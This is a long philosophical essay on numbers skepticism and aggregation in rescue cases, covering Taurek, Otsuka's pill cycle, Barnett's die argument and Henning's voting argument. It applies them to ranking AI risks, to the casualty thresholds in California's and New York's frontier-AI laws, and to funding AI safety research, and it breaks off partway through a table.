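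In *Moral Aggregation*, a review of Hirose's 2015 book of the same name, Mendola (2015) explains how Hirose applies this broader kind of aggregation to rescues. Hirose thinks saving the five without giving David a chance is unfair to him, but that the additional lives matter more than this unfairness. With 1,000 people on one side and 1,001 on the other, the unfairness to the 1,000 might matter more than the one additional life, and a coin toss could be right. If Hirose is right, we can respect the separateness of persons and still combine their interests. But his view is compatible with thinking that plain addition leaves out fairness or equality, and it does not justify ranking options by the number of deaths alone.

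### Equal losses and trivial ones

Some philosophers still think that separateness should make us wary of aggregation. Steuwer, for example, argues in a doctoral thesis from the London School of Economics that respecting it means considering each person's point of view separately. Otsuka thinks numbers skepticism would follow if that meant comparing claims only in pairs. But you can consider the drug case from each of the six patients' points of view and still not know what to do when they conflict. Brink (2020) similarly thinks, in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, that in distributive justice the separateness of persons "poses, rather than resolves" questions about aggregation.

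Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, divides the objection into a refusal to add up value when judging outcomes and a refusal to aggregate when deciding what people ought to do. Taurek refused to do either. Someone who accepts only the second refusal could agree that five deaths are worse than one and still think, like Doggett, that you may save David. But they would need a reason to treat duties differently from outcomes, and separateness does not provide one in the drug case, because all six patients are equally separate.

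The objection is more useful when the losses are unequal. Parfit, discussing his example of one person's agony and many people's minor pains, noted that the one person would prefer the agony to bearing a thousand of the minor pains himself. His preference does not settle whether a thousand of these pains would also be worse than the agony if a thousand people had one each, because then nobody would have to bear anything as bad as the agony. Rawls criticized this kind of inference, which extends one person's preference about his own life to many people. The argument for saving the five does not rely on it, because nobody can die five times and so there is no such preference to extend.

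Rejecting the inference does not prove that trivial losses can never outweigh a death. Parfit tried to explain why many small pains might never be as bad as one agony. Perhaps slight pains do not make an outcome worse at all, in which case "no number of zeroes could amount to one". But that explanation fails for any pain that matters a little. Cardinal Newman believed that sin was infinitely worse than pain, so no amount of pain could be as bad as one small sin. Parfit found a similar claim about agony and minor pain implausible, since enough minor pain would be worse for the same person than agony. Chappell thinks it is false that a large harm to one person always outweighs smaller harms to any number of others.

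Still, many people are more confident that a death outweighs any number of headaches than they are in any theory of why it does. The separateness of persons offers part of an explanation, because no one can complain of more than a headache, however many people have one. In the drug case, by contrast, each of the five can complain of losing their life.

Risk is harder to classify. Ranking dangers by expected deaths means treating 100 small increases in risk as equally bad whether one person bears them all or 100 people bear one each. Someone who objects to adding up headaches may object to this as well, because none of the 100 people faces a prospect nearly as bad as certain death. But if one of them does die, that person loses as much as David would.

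## Whether numbers skepticism is consistent

A skeptic can resist most arguments for counting people by rejecting a premise. Otsuka tried to use only premises the skeptic already accepts. In the first of his two examples, he found her beliefs surprising but consistent, and in the second he thought they left her with no acceptable choice.

### A herb that makes the drug go further

Al, Bob and Cait will each die without a drug, and you have enough to save one of them. You are about to give it to Al when you find a herb that makes the drug strong enough to save any two. Even a skeptic now thinks it would be wrong to save only Al, because you could also save Bob at no loss to Al. But she won't say that you must save Bob and Cait rather than Al, since that would mean counting people when their interests conflict. She can say that you must save two people, and that you may choose any two.

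Now suppose you can no longer save Al together with anyone else. You can still save any one of the three, or Bob and Cait together. Usually, if you have a duty to do one of several things and only one remains possible, you must do it. Otsuka's example is a credit card agreement that requires you to clear your balance each month or pay interest. If you can't clear the balance, you owe the interest. By the same reasoning, you would now have to save Bob and Cait, and the skeptic would have accepted a duty to save the greater number.

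To avoid this, the skeptic has to say that you may save Al alone after all. Otsuka expects people to find this odd, but he sees no contradiction in it. Saving Al alone was wrong only because you could have saved him and somebody else. You no longer can, so her objection to saving him alone no longer applies.

The skeptic does break a plausible principle of rational choice. Otsuka suggests that if you should prefer one option to another when you have many options, you should still prefer it when you have fewer, as long as both remain available. The skeptic preferred saving Bob and Cait to saving Al alone when the herb could save any two, but she has no preference between them when she has fewer options.

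Otsuka compares this principle to one from the economist Amartya Sen, under which an option you choose from a set must also be chosen from any subset that contains it. The skeptic can accept Sen's principle, because saving Bob and Cait is permissible in both situations. Muñoz explains that Taurek only has to give up a different principle, Sen's property β, under which adding a third option to two permissible ones cannot make only one of them wrong.

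Many people already reject property β without noticing. In an example Muñoz mentions, two children are inside a burning building. If you could reach only one, you could permissibly go in for that child or stay out because of the danger. If you could save both at no extra risk, you could still permissibly stay out, but it would be wrong to go in and save only one. Adding an option has made one of two permissible choices wrong, so the skeptic's verdict about the herb is not unusual.

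### Three pills and four patients

Otsuka's other example involves losses of different sizes. A disease has paralyzed all the limbs of four people, and you have three pills. One pill would restore both arms to Al, Bob or Cait, and extra pills would not help them further. Cohen's *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) calls the fourth person Susan. She would recover one arm with her first pill, the other arm with her second and a leg with her third. Otsuka assumes that recovering two limbs is about twice as good for a person as recovering one, and recovering three about three times as good. If you use all the pills, you have four options.

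| Pills for Susan | Limbs restored to Al | To Bob | To Cait | To Susan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Otsuka's skeptic thinks you ought to restore two limbs to one person rather than one limb to another. The only difference between giving Susan no pills and giving her one is whether a pill restores both of Cait's arms or one of Susan's, so the skeptic would give Susan none. She also prefers giving Susan one pill to giving her two, because Bob would gain more from the second pill, and two to three, because Al would gain more from the third. She has another reason in these last two comparisons, since without the pill Bob or Al would have no working limbs, while Susan would already have at least one.

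The remaining comparison is between giving Susan all three pills and giving her none. She would recover three limbs, and the others would recover two each. The skeptic compares Susan with Al, then with Bob, then with Cait, and each time Susan has more to gain. Since the skeptic refuses to add the other three people's gains together, she prefers to give Susan all the pills. If each number is the number of pills Susan gets and ">" means "is preferable to", the skeptic's preferences are

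0 > 1 > 2 > 3 > 0

Whatever you do with the pills, the skeptic has to say that you should have done something else.

Two commitments produce this cycle:

- **No aggregation.** Only the claims of individuals, taken one by one, decide whom you have a duty to help.
- **Priority for the greater individual loss.** If you can spare one person a serious harm or another person a clearly lesser one, you should, other things being equal, spare the first person.

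The skeptic's first three preferences require only the priority for greater losses, but preferring to give Susan everything rather than nothing also requires her refusal to combine different people's claims. She can avoid the cycle by dropping either commitment. If she lets claims combine, she can say that restoring two limbs to each of three people is better than restoring three limbs to Susan, and that giving Susan no pills is best. If she drops the priority for greater losses, she loses Otsuka's reason for every step in the cycle. But then she would have no general duty to prevent one person's death rather than another person's paralysis. Otsuka thinks this is even harder to believe than numbers skepticism, and that worries about adding up people's claims don't support it.

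A view can let numbers count without adding up limbs. Leximin, which gives priority to the worst off, ranks the options in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 without a cycle. The pill case is therefore a better argument against ignoring numbers than for ranking options by their totals.

### Who is caught in the cycle

In 2006 Kirsten Meyer proposed a weaker version of the priority for greater losses. As Cohen explains her view, you should first help whoever is worse off. If two people start equally badly off and you could do either of them serious good, neither has a stronger claim, even if you could do more for one. All four patients start out equally paralyzed, and every pill would do serious good for whoever took it, so Meyer's skeptic prefers none of the options and gives everyone a chance of treatment.

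Cohen objects with an example based on *Star Trek*. Spock and Uhura are falling into separate volcanoes, and Captain Kirk can save only one. Both would suffer terribly, but Spock would suffer far more because of his half-Vulcan body. It seems clear that Kirk should save Spock, but Meyer's principle gives him no reason to. Cohen adds a principle that gives Kirk a reason to save Spock, and uses it to build a new cycle.

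In this version, four people face equally severe pain. Three of them would each get nine-tenths relief from one pill, while the fourth would need three pills for complete relief. The last step of the cycle depends on ranking complete relief for one person clearly above nine-tenths relief for another. Cohen stipulates that the difference is significant, but a skeptic could reasonably treat these claims as equal and avoid the cycle. Otsuka's original figures are more convincing, because three limbs are clearly more than two.

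Cohen also thinks Otsuka's conclusion is too broad. Someone who favors a weighted lottery is a numbers skeptic by Otsuka's definition, because she denies that you must simply save the larger group. But she can refuse to rank giving Susan everything above giving her nothing, and draw names to decide who gets medicine first. She isn't ignoring numbers, because the larger group's size affects its members' chances. Kamm and Scanlon also dispute that a ban on aggregation rules out counting people at all. Cohen therefore directs the argument only at Taurek's view that numbers don't count.

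His claim that this narrower argument uses nothing Taurek explicitly rejected isn't quite right. Taurek thought a bystander could save one person's arm and let another person die, so he rejected the priority for greater losses in the form that Otsuka and Cohen need. Muñoz considers it an open question whether cycles like Otsuka's should worry Taurek. Chapman wonders why Taurek didn't extend his view by comparing unequal losses in pairs, and suggests that he may have been uncomfortable with some of the implications. Liao, in *Who Is Afraid of Numbers?* (2008), considers another reading, on which different people's losses cannot be weighed against each other at all. This reading would avoid the cycle, but Liao notes that it is hard to reconcile with something else Taurek said.

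Taurek accepted that when the difference between two losses is large enough, he would spare the person facing the greater one. That concession creates a problem for his view in a larger version of the pill case. Suppose 101 people each face a hundred weeks of pain, and you have a hundred pills. For everyone except Susan, one pill would prevent ten weeks of pain, and extra pills would do nothing more. For Susan, each pill would prevent one week. Any pill you gave Susan could instead spare someone else ten times as much pain. But giving Susan all the pills would spare her a hundred weeks, ten times as much as anyone else could be spared.

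If a tenfold difference is large enough for Taurek, he faces the same cycle. If he requires a thousandfold difference, a case with a million pills will provide it. He could avoid the cycle by saying that no multiple is enough by itself, and that the greater loss must also be of a much more serious kind. But he would need to say more about when this answer applies.

### Judging all the options together

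Other philosophers defend the skeptic by questioning how Otsuka compares the options. Kamm argued that if each person needed one pill, a skeptic might prefer restoring three limbs to one person over restoring two to another, without thinking that Susan should get three pills. This is sensible, but a skeptic can't easily use it, because the obvious reason to care how much medicine Susan uses is that it could have helped several other people, and the skeptic has refused to let their claims combine.

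Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, who gave the argument about armor for the two outposts, thought that Kamm's replies failed and offered their own in 2007. They held that we compare people in pairs to find a choice we can justify to each of them, and that whether we can justify a choice depends on all the options we had. On their account, a person has a complaint about an option if it would leave him among the worst off and another option would have helped him without making anyone else as badly off as he is.

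If Susan gets three pills, Al can complain, because giving her two would have restored his arms without leaving anyone else with no working limbs. If she gets two, Bob can complain for the same reason. But if she gets one, you could have helped Cait only by leaving Susan with no working limbs. If she gets none, you could have helped Susan only by leaving Cait or others with no working limbs. Nobody can complain about either of the last two options, so the skeptic may choose either.

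They made a similar point about the herb. Otsuka's principle about larger and smaller sets is plausible only if an option's ranking doesn't depend on what else is available, and they think the ranking does depend on that.

Their method avoids the cycle, but it requires the skeptic to give up part of the priority she gives to greater losses. She may now give the last pill to Susan, who would recover one arm, although Cait would have recovered two. Hsieh and his coauthors also considered letting Susan complain if she gets nothing, on the grounds that she could have gained more than anyone else. That would make giving Susan one pill the best option, which is even worse for anyone who thought that Cait had the stronger claim.

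### Twenty-six buttons

A skeptic can reply that people who count numbers face cycles too. Otsuka imagines 26 buttons, labeled *a* to *z*, and you may press only one. Button *a* spares one person an afternoon of the most excruciating pain. Button *b* spares two other people an afternoon of slightly milder pain, *c* spares four people pain that is slightly milder again, and so on. Button *z* spares about 34 million people an afternoon of the mildest pain.

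Option *a* spares one person excruciating pain. Each later option spares twice as many people a slightly milder pain, until *z* spares a great many people the mildest pain. Most people prefer each option to the one before it, because they think it is better to spare twice as many people a slightly smaller harm. But they also prefer *a* to *z*, because they think it is better to spare one person excruciating pain than to spare any number of people the mildest pain.

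Otsuka thought this cycle might be easier to repair because it depends on many tiny steps, like the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Voorhoeve and Binmore's *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* examines a related puzzle, in which each repetition of an action seems worth its negligible drawback, but the drawbacks eventually outweigh the benefits. Otsuka credits them with the suggestion that people mistakenly ignore very small differences in how much others are harmed. If so, someone who counts numbers could correct the mistake and keep most of her other beliefs. The skeptic's cycle has only four steps, and each involves a difference of a whole limb, so ignoring tiny differences can't explain it.

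Someone who simply adds up pain avoids the cycle. If each step makes the pain only slightly milder while doubling the number of people, the total pain spared keeps growing, and *z* is the best button. But this view requires letting one person suffer excruciating pain to spare 34 million people something barely unpleasant.

Otsuka left room for a third set of principles that avoids both cycles. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a partially aggregative theory, which would put saving many people from being permanently bedridden ahead of preventing one death, but would let no number of very minor harms outweigh a death. This theory also produces cycles, and *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera 2017) argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems they cause. One old worry, which Privitera traces to Frank Ramsey, is that a person with cyclic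 preferences might pay a little for each swap to an option she prefers and end up poorer with the option she started with. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who foresaw this could avoid it.

Willenken, in *Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012), argues that almost any recognizable version of common-sense morality leads to cycles. *Action Individuation and Deontic Cycling* (2012) replies that these cycles appear only because Willenken distinguishes actions in an unusual way. Cohen concedes that if Willenken is right, a cycle gives us little reason to reject Taurek's view. Otsuka was less willing to excuse the skeptic, since the skeptic's view still has the fault even if opposing views share it.

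### Ranking AI risks of different severity

None of these philosophers applied the cycles to AI, but the pill case can be extended to a funder who ranks AI risks. If each risk threatens different people and the funder can prevent only one, a skeptic can rank them consistently by the greatest loss to any one person. She would fix medical software that will kill ten people before software that will blind a thousand, and she would do either before preventing a leak of a million people's private messages. This order contains no cycle, though many people would object to it.

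The cycle can appear when the funder divides a budget. Suppose the funder has three grants, each enough to fix one software fault. Three medical devices have one fault each, which will take two years of good health from every user. A fourth device, with different users, has three faults, each of which will take one year from every user. If the skeptic compares the faults one at a time, she fixes the first three devices. If she compares spending the whole budget on those three with spending it all on the fourth, she prefers the fourth, because each of its users would gain three years and nobody else could gain more than two. A committee that followed her preferences and compared budgets two at a time could end up with any of the four possible budgets, depending on which it discussed first.

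The funder could decide by adding up healthy years. If all four devices have the same number of users, the funder should fix the first three. If the fourth has ten times as many users as each of the others, the funder should spend all three grants on it.

A funder who counts people but refuses to let minor harms outweigh deaths may instead face the cycle with the buttons. A long list of AI risks could run from deaths through disabilities and lost income to brief service outages, with each harm slightly milder than the last but affecting twice as many people. To rank the whole list consistently, the funder could accept that enough outages are worse than a death, or could go strictly by severity and put one death ahead of any number of serious disabilities. Neither cycle arises if every risk on the list is certain to kill the people it threatens and all those people have the same amount to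 lose.

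## Choosing before anyone knows who will die

In the drug case, you know before you choose who would die under each option. Taurek was less opposed to counting the numbers when people agree on a rule before anyone knows who will be in which group. In a passage that Barnett quotes in *Save the Five*, he supposed that the people in danger had bought a rescue ship together and had equal claims to it. When they bought it, none of them knew whether he would be in the smaller or the larger group in an emergency. Taurek thought they might all agree to use the ship to save as many people as possible, because this policy "maximizes each individual's chances of benefiting from the resource".

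Suppose the ship has six owners, and each is equally likely to be the one who ends up alone. If the captain always goes to the larger group, each owner has a 5/6 chance of rescue. If he tosses a coin, each has a 1/2 chance. A proportional lottery gives each a 26/36 chance, or about 72%, because an owner has a 5/6 chance of being in the larger group, which wins with probability 5/6, and a 1/6 chance of being alone, in which case he wins with probability 1/6. Anyone who wants to live has reason to vote for saving the larger group, and can do so without agreeing that five deaths are worse than one.

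It is less clear whether the owners must actually have made this agreement. Course notes from Pomona College take Taurek to mean that the captain should flip a coin if they haven't. But Taurek wrote that the owners had agreed "theoretically, anyway", which suggests that the captain could also follow a policy they would have accepted if asked. That is a weaker justification to give someone left behind, since he never actually agreed to the policy.

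In either form, the concession covers only resources that the people in danger share, so it doesn't apply to the owner of the drug, whereas Barnett's own argument does. His argument starts from the premise that if you can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else, you should. He thinks even a firm skeptic can accept this.

### One die and six people

Six people, numbered 1 to 6, are about to go to two islands. Yesterday someone rolled a die. The person whose number came up will go alone to the smaller island, and the other five will go to the bigger one. Nobody knows the result, and you have to decide now where to send the only rescue ship.

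Barnett begins with a simpler choice about one person, Alex, who will die unless you press the right button. A die has already been rolled, but you don't know the result. Button *s* saves Alex only if the die showed a 1, and button *b* saves him only if it showed anything else. Pressing *b* gives him a 5/6 chance of survival instead of 1/6, and almost everyone would agree that you should press it. The roll has already settled which button would save him, so the 5/6 reflects only what you have reason to believe, and you have nothing else to base your choice on.

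Now suppose you have a pair of buttons for each of the six. For person 3, *s* saves her only if the die showed a 3, and *b* saves her only if it did not. Each pair affects one person, so if you should press *b* for Alex, it seems that you should press *b* for all of them. Pressing *b* six times saves the five people whose numbers did not come up, the same five you would save by sending the ship to the bigger island.

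A skeptic might reply that six separate decisions are not the same as one decision about everybody. Barnett therefore combines them into a single choice among plans, each of which assigns either *s* or *b* to each of the six people. There are 2⁶, or 64, possible plans.

| People who get *b* | Number of plans | How many people survive | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ship to the smaller island) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
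| 1 | 6 | 0 or 2 | About 1.67 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 or 3 | About 2.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 or 5 | About 3.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 or 6 | About 4.33 |
| 6 (ship to the bigger island) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Changing an *s* to a *b* in any plan raises that person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6. Nobody else's fate changes, because it depends only on the die and their own letter. Such a change can improve every one of the 64 plans except the one that gives everyone a *b*. This reasoning doesn't require comparing the sizes of two groups or adding one person's loss to another's.

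The argument draws heavily on the philosopher Caspar Hare's *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), which argued that you may do what is best in expectation for everyone, because you may act in one person's expected interests and dealing with a group can consist of many dealings with individuals. Philosophers call this way of judging *ex ante* because it depends on each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Judging *ex post* instead depends on the losses people would suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be.

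### Refusing a better chance

Barnett uses "hard line" for the view that you need not send the ship to the five even when nobody knows who they are. Anyone who holds this view has to reject a step in the argument.

She could deny that you must press *b* for Alex. But if you need not raise his chance from 1/6 to 5/6, presumably you need not raise it from 1% to 99% either, and this comes close to denying any duty to rescue people. Her view would also be radical about a case with only one person, whereas Taurek's view is supposed to be about conflicts between people.

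She could prefer a plan that gives five people a *b* and one person an *s*. Some *ex post* theories favor it because it has a 1/6 chance of saving everyone, whereas sending the ship to the five is certain to leave somebody dead. Barnett finds it "morally bankrupt", since it cuts one person's chance from 5/6 to 1/6 only to tie that person's fate to the others'. His table gives the worst result as no survivors, but with a single die it is four. The plan doesn't help a skeptic much anyway, because it saves more people than going to the smaller island would, whatever the die shows.

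Or she could accept that you must send the ship to the five when all 64 plans are available, but not when you can only choose between the islands. Barnett sees no merit in this. A skeptic might defend it by comparison with the burning building, where it is wrong to save only one child if you could save both. But the objection to saving only one child disappears when you can't save both. The reason for sending the ship to the bigger island remains when the two islands are the only options, because doing so still raises every person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6. It would be strange if you had to improve one person's chance but didn't have to improve all six at once.

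### What you would have to know

A skeptic's more natural reply, which Barnett calls the "soft line", is to agree that you must save the five when nobody knows who is where, but say that the drug case is different because you know who will die if you save the five. When you know this, going to the larger group no longer gives everyone the best chance.

Hare discussed a related puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people shut inside suitcases unless you push a sixth suitcase, with another person inside, off a bridge. Nobody, including the people inside, knows who is in which suitcase. As *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem* presents the argument, you could phone all six, and each would have reason to tell you to push. A commenter on the post *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases* objected that you do know whom you will kill: "the one in the suitcase".

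You could say the same about the islands. You can call whoever is on the smaller island Sam and say that Sam will die if you send the ship to the five, but you have only made up a name. Barnett then adds information a little at a time. If you list the six alphabetically by surname and learn that the second person is alone, it is hard to believe that this releases you from a duty you had a minute ago. Learning the person's first name, full name or social security number, or seeing a photograph, does not seem important enough either.

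Barnett thinks the most promising defense of the soft line is Hare's idea that it may matter whether you know people in a "normatively rich" way, with real detail about their lives. He leaves open whether even this makes a moral difference. If it does, Taurek's view applies only in the rare case where you know all six people well but have no special concern for any of them. Most people already think you may save a close friend, and when all six are strangers, as in Taurek's own example, you would have to save the five. You would also have to save the larger number when sending aid to distant people you have never met.

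The skeptic might instead say that you must follow the numbers only until the die lands, because after that somebody has already lost. But the die had landed in Alex's case too, and you should still press *b* for him. A better reply is that the six people will soon know where they are, even if you don't. Barnett assumes that only the rescuer's knowledge matters. If you are trying to justify your choice to each person, though, it seems relevant that the one on the smaller island can see the ship sailing away and would no longer agree to it. He could say that you may have given him the best odds on your evidence, but he knows better. But this reply makes your duty depend on facts you cannot find out. You can't act on what he knows if you don't know it, and going to the smaller island at random would leave the other five with the same complaint.

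### Asking the people in danger

If the people on the islands do know where they are, you could ask them whom to save. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, argues that someone whose life is at stake has a claim to a say in the rescue as well as a claim to help. Even when you can't rescue everyone, you can give everyone an equal vote. Henning holds, relying on May's theorem, that majority rule gives each voter as much influence as impartiality allows. If everyone votes for their own rescue, you will save the larger group.

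This argument depends on how the people at risk vote, not on how many of them survive. In one of Henning's examples, three castaways, two on one island and one on another, all radio the captain to ask him to toss a coin. The captain would rather save two people than one, but Henning thinks he should do as they ask, much as a surgeon should respect a patient's refusal of an operation. A captain who cuts them off and announces that he will save the greater number has wronged all three, and by this argument his choice is no better than saving the one.

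If the radio is broken, the captain should go by his best guess about how the castaways would vote. Henning compares this to a fire at a friend's house, where the firefighters can save either her diary or her stamp collection. You think she would be better off with the diary, but she has often said that she would take the stamps to a desert island. If you cannot reach her, you should tell the firefighters to save the stamps. A rescuer who knows nothing else about the castaways can reasonably assume that each wants their own group saved.

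This also gives Henning a reply to Taurek's claim that you may do for David what he may do for himself. Henning points out that when David owns the drug, he has a right to decide both because it is his and because his life depends on it. When you own the drug, only the first reason applies to you.

Defenders of lotteries could accept all of this and draw one ballot at random. If everyone votes for their own rescue, the result is a proportional lottery. Henning objects that people who care about chances should be able to vote on the chances themselves, and that this lets one voter take control. Suppose eight people want to give the first island a 90% chance, and a ninth wants 80%. If she votes for 0% instead, a random draw among the nine ballots gives that island an overall chance of (8 × 90% + 0%)/9 = 80%, which is the result she wanted.

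Taurek's ship owners and Henning's voters make the same choice as long as nobody knows who will be alone, because saving the larger group gives each of the six the best chance. Once they know, the vote is five to one. Under Taurek's agreement, the person who is alone is bound because he accepted the choice, or would have accepted it, when it was in his interest. On Henning's argument, he is bound even if it was never in his interest, because he had as much say as anyone else. Henning's argument is therefore more useful when people already know they will lose, but a skeptic has to accept more to be convinced by it. Someone who thinks that unanimity treats people as equally as majority rule does has no reason to give way to the other five.

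### More than fifty people in one incident

Two American states have written a specific number of casualties into their laws on advanced AI. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it is the first law of its kind in the country and took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law and take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

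Both laws cover "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to either of two results:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss

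The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same figures and nearly the same definition.

The choice of 50 looks somewhat arbitrary. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gave the threshold as more than 100 people. The rule also doesn't rank risks by expected deaths. A risk to 51 people and a risk to 51 million both qualify, and the definition sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material". It counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people would meet the threshold, but one that killed 50 and hurt nobody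 else would not. Otsuka's skeptic, who gives priority to whoever stands to lose most, would find that hard to defend.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under both laws, these companies set their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. Before the laws took effect, some companies used much larger figures for the harms they were trying to prevent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, also gave thousands of deaths as an example of a catastrophe.

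The laws still cover some smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person dies or is injured as a result, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The threshold of 50 mainly determines which dangers a company has to plan for.

### Who would agree to the threshold

A numbers skeptic can accept much of this without relying on any agreement. Requiring a company to publish its plans for preventing a large disaster does not usually take help away from anyone else in danger, so it is closer to a no-conflict case. Conflict arises when the same safety staff could work on either a danger that meets the threshold or one that does not.

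Suppose a company has a million customers who all face the same two dangers, and its staff can deal with only one. The first is a 1% chance of a single incident that would kill 1,000 people. The second is a fault that will kill 40 people, each in a separate accident. Only the first can count as a catastrophic risk, but removing it would lower each customer's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, while removing the second would lower it by 1 in 25,000. If the customers could agree on a policy in advance, they would all tell the staff to fix the fault. If the chance of the large incident were 10%, they would all choose to prevent the incident instead.

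Taurek's reason for agreeing to save the most people therefore supports reducing expected deaths, provided that everyone is equally exposed. It does not support a threshold based on the size of an incident. There may be other reasons to single out large incidents. For example, they could overwhelm hospitals or cause more damage than a company could pay for. A skeptic could accept the threshold on those grounds, or as a rough guide to where most of the danger lies, but someone would have to show that it is a good guide.

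The agreement also fails for people who know they will do worse under it. Someone who relies on a medical device that only a few hundred people use may face almost all of her risk from AI in incidents too small to count. She is like the fisherman who always goes out alone, who was never likely to benefit from a rule of saving the larger group. Someone with reason to fear a lawful use of AI by the federal government is in a similar position, because both laws exclude such harm from the definition, however many people it kills. Patients who will certainly die without a treatment would not agree to spend the money on slightly reducing everyone's risk instead, and people not yet born cannot agree to anything.

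Taurek thought it would be unfair to charge David for a rescue service that would always leave him behind. New York avoids part of this problem because large developers, not the public, pay for the office that administers its law. So the woman with the medical device does not have to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. She may still be worse off if a company moves staff from her device to a larger danger.

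Henning could say that the threshold binds her anyway if she had an equal vote on it. Elected legislatures passed both laws, which roughly meets that condition, but most of the people around the world whom a frontier model could harm have no vote in California or New York. Henning also limits the argument to rescues, in which everyone comes to harm if nobody makes a decision. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model is in a different situation, because people would be safe from that model if the company did nothing. Even if a million people who expected to benefit voted for the release, Henning's argument would not justify endangering fifty others who voted against it.

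## Small cuts in a risk to very many people

Customers who all face the same two dangers can agree in advance which one a company should remove. Arthur, the philanthropist in Curran's example, cannot appeal to such an agreement, because his ten patients already know they will die without treatment. His other option is the AI security research, which would halve a one-in-a-million risk to 100 million people and so avert 50 expected deaths, five times as many as the treatment. Curran argues that anyone who refuses to add up different people's claims must still tell Arthur to treat the patients, whether they measure claims ex ante or ex post.

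### What each person stands to gain

To judge the choice ex ante, Arthur can ask how much the research would improve each citizen's prospects. It would lower each of the 100 million citizens' chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by the same amount, 5 in 10 million. A patient's chance of dying would fall from certainty to almost nothing, so each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as any citizen's. If Arthur compares claims only in pairs, the patients win every comparison. They would still win if the country had ten billion people and the research averted 5,000 expected deaths, because extra citizens do not make any one citizen's claim stronger.

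Curran illustrates how weak such claims are with the example of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people would agree that he should cross.

This is convincing about Harry, but it compares one person with one other person. Suppose ten children will survive only if 100 million people each cross a road, and each crossing carries a 1 in 2 million chance of death. About 50 of the people crossing will die. Someone who could call them all back would seem to have a good reason to do so, even though none of them faces more danger than Harry might. A skeptic has to deny that the 50 deaths provide that reason, and Harry's example doesn't support that denial.

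*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante view as a form of contractualism. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes Frick's main example in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 and the first has a value of 8. Each child's guardian, if concerned only with that child, would choose the second vaccine. Frick would therefore use it, although about a thousand children will die.

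Frick would not use a third vaccine that is certain to fail a thousand children whose names the doctors already know. Each of those children's claim against certain death is much stronger than anyone's claim against a paralyzed leg. He distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will die.

Arthur's choice is more like another of Frick's examples, because neither option is best for everybody. A miner called Jones is trapped underground. The money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones, who has more at stake than any of the others. But if there were 1,000 other miners, the same risk reduction would save 20 lives in expectation, and Frick concedes that his view then "goes too far". He would add a principle that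 gives weight to the greater loss of life.

Rüger objects that a theory explains little if its defenders can bring in another principle whenever they dislike the result. The concession also makes it hard to say what Frick should tell Arthur. The safety work would save twice as many lives in expectation as rescuing Jones in the first mine, and twenty times as many in the second. Arthur's research would save five times as many as the treatment, but Frick does not say how large the difference must be before saving more lives takes priority.

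### An average that never happens

Ex post, Arthur would ask about "the person who would die if I don't fund the research", whoever that turns out to be. A forum *Summary* of an earlier version of Curran's paper illustrates the difference with a variation on the drug case. Bernard will die unless he gets all five doses of a medicine. Exactly one of five other people will develop the same disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard is certain to die without the medicine and each of the others has a one in five chance of dying, so he should get it. Ex post, one person dies either way, and the loss is equally great, so neither side has the stronger claim.

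Arthur could try to reason about the citizens in the same way. If he pays for the treatment, he might expect 100 citizens to die. If he pays for the research, he might expect ten patients and 50 citizens to die, which is 40 fewer deaths. Curran accepts this reasoning for a variant in which the citizens' risks are independent, as they would be if AI systems caused separate accidents. The research would then almost certainly save between 30 and 70 people. Each of them would have as much to lose as a patient, so a contractualist who breaks ties by counting people would fund the research. Someone who agreed with Taurek could choose either option.

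But the AI catastrophe in the original example is a single event.

| Arthur's choice | Chance that AI kills nobody | Chance that AI kills 100 million people | Expected deaths from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 100 |
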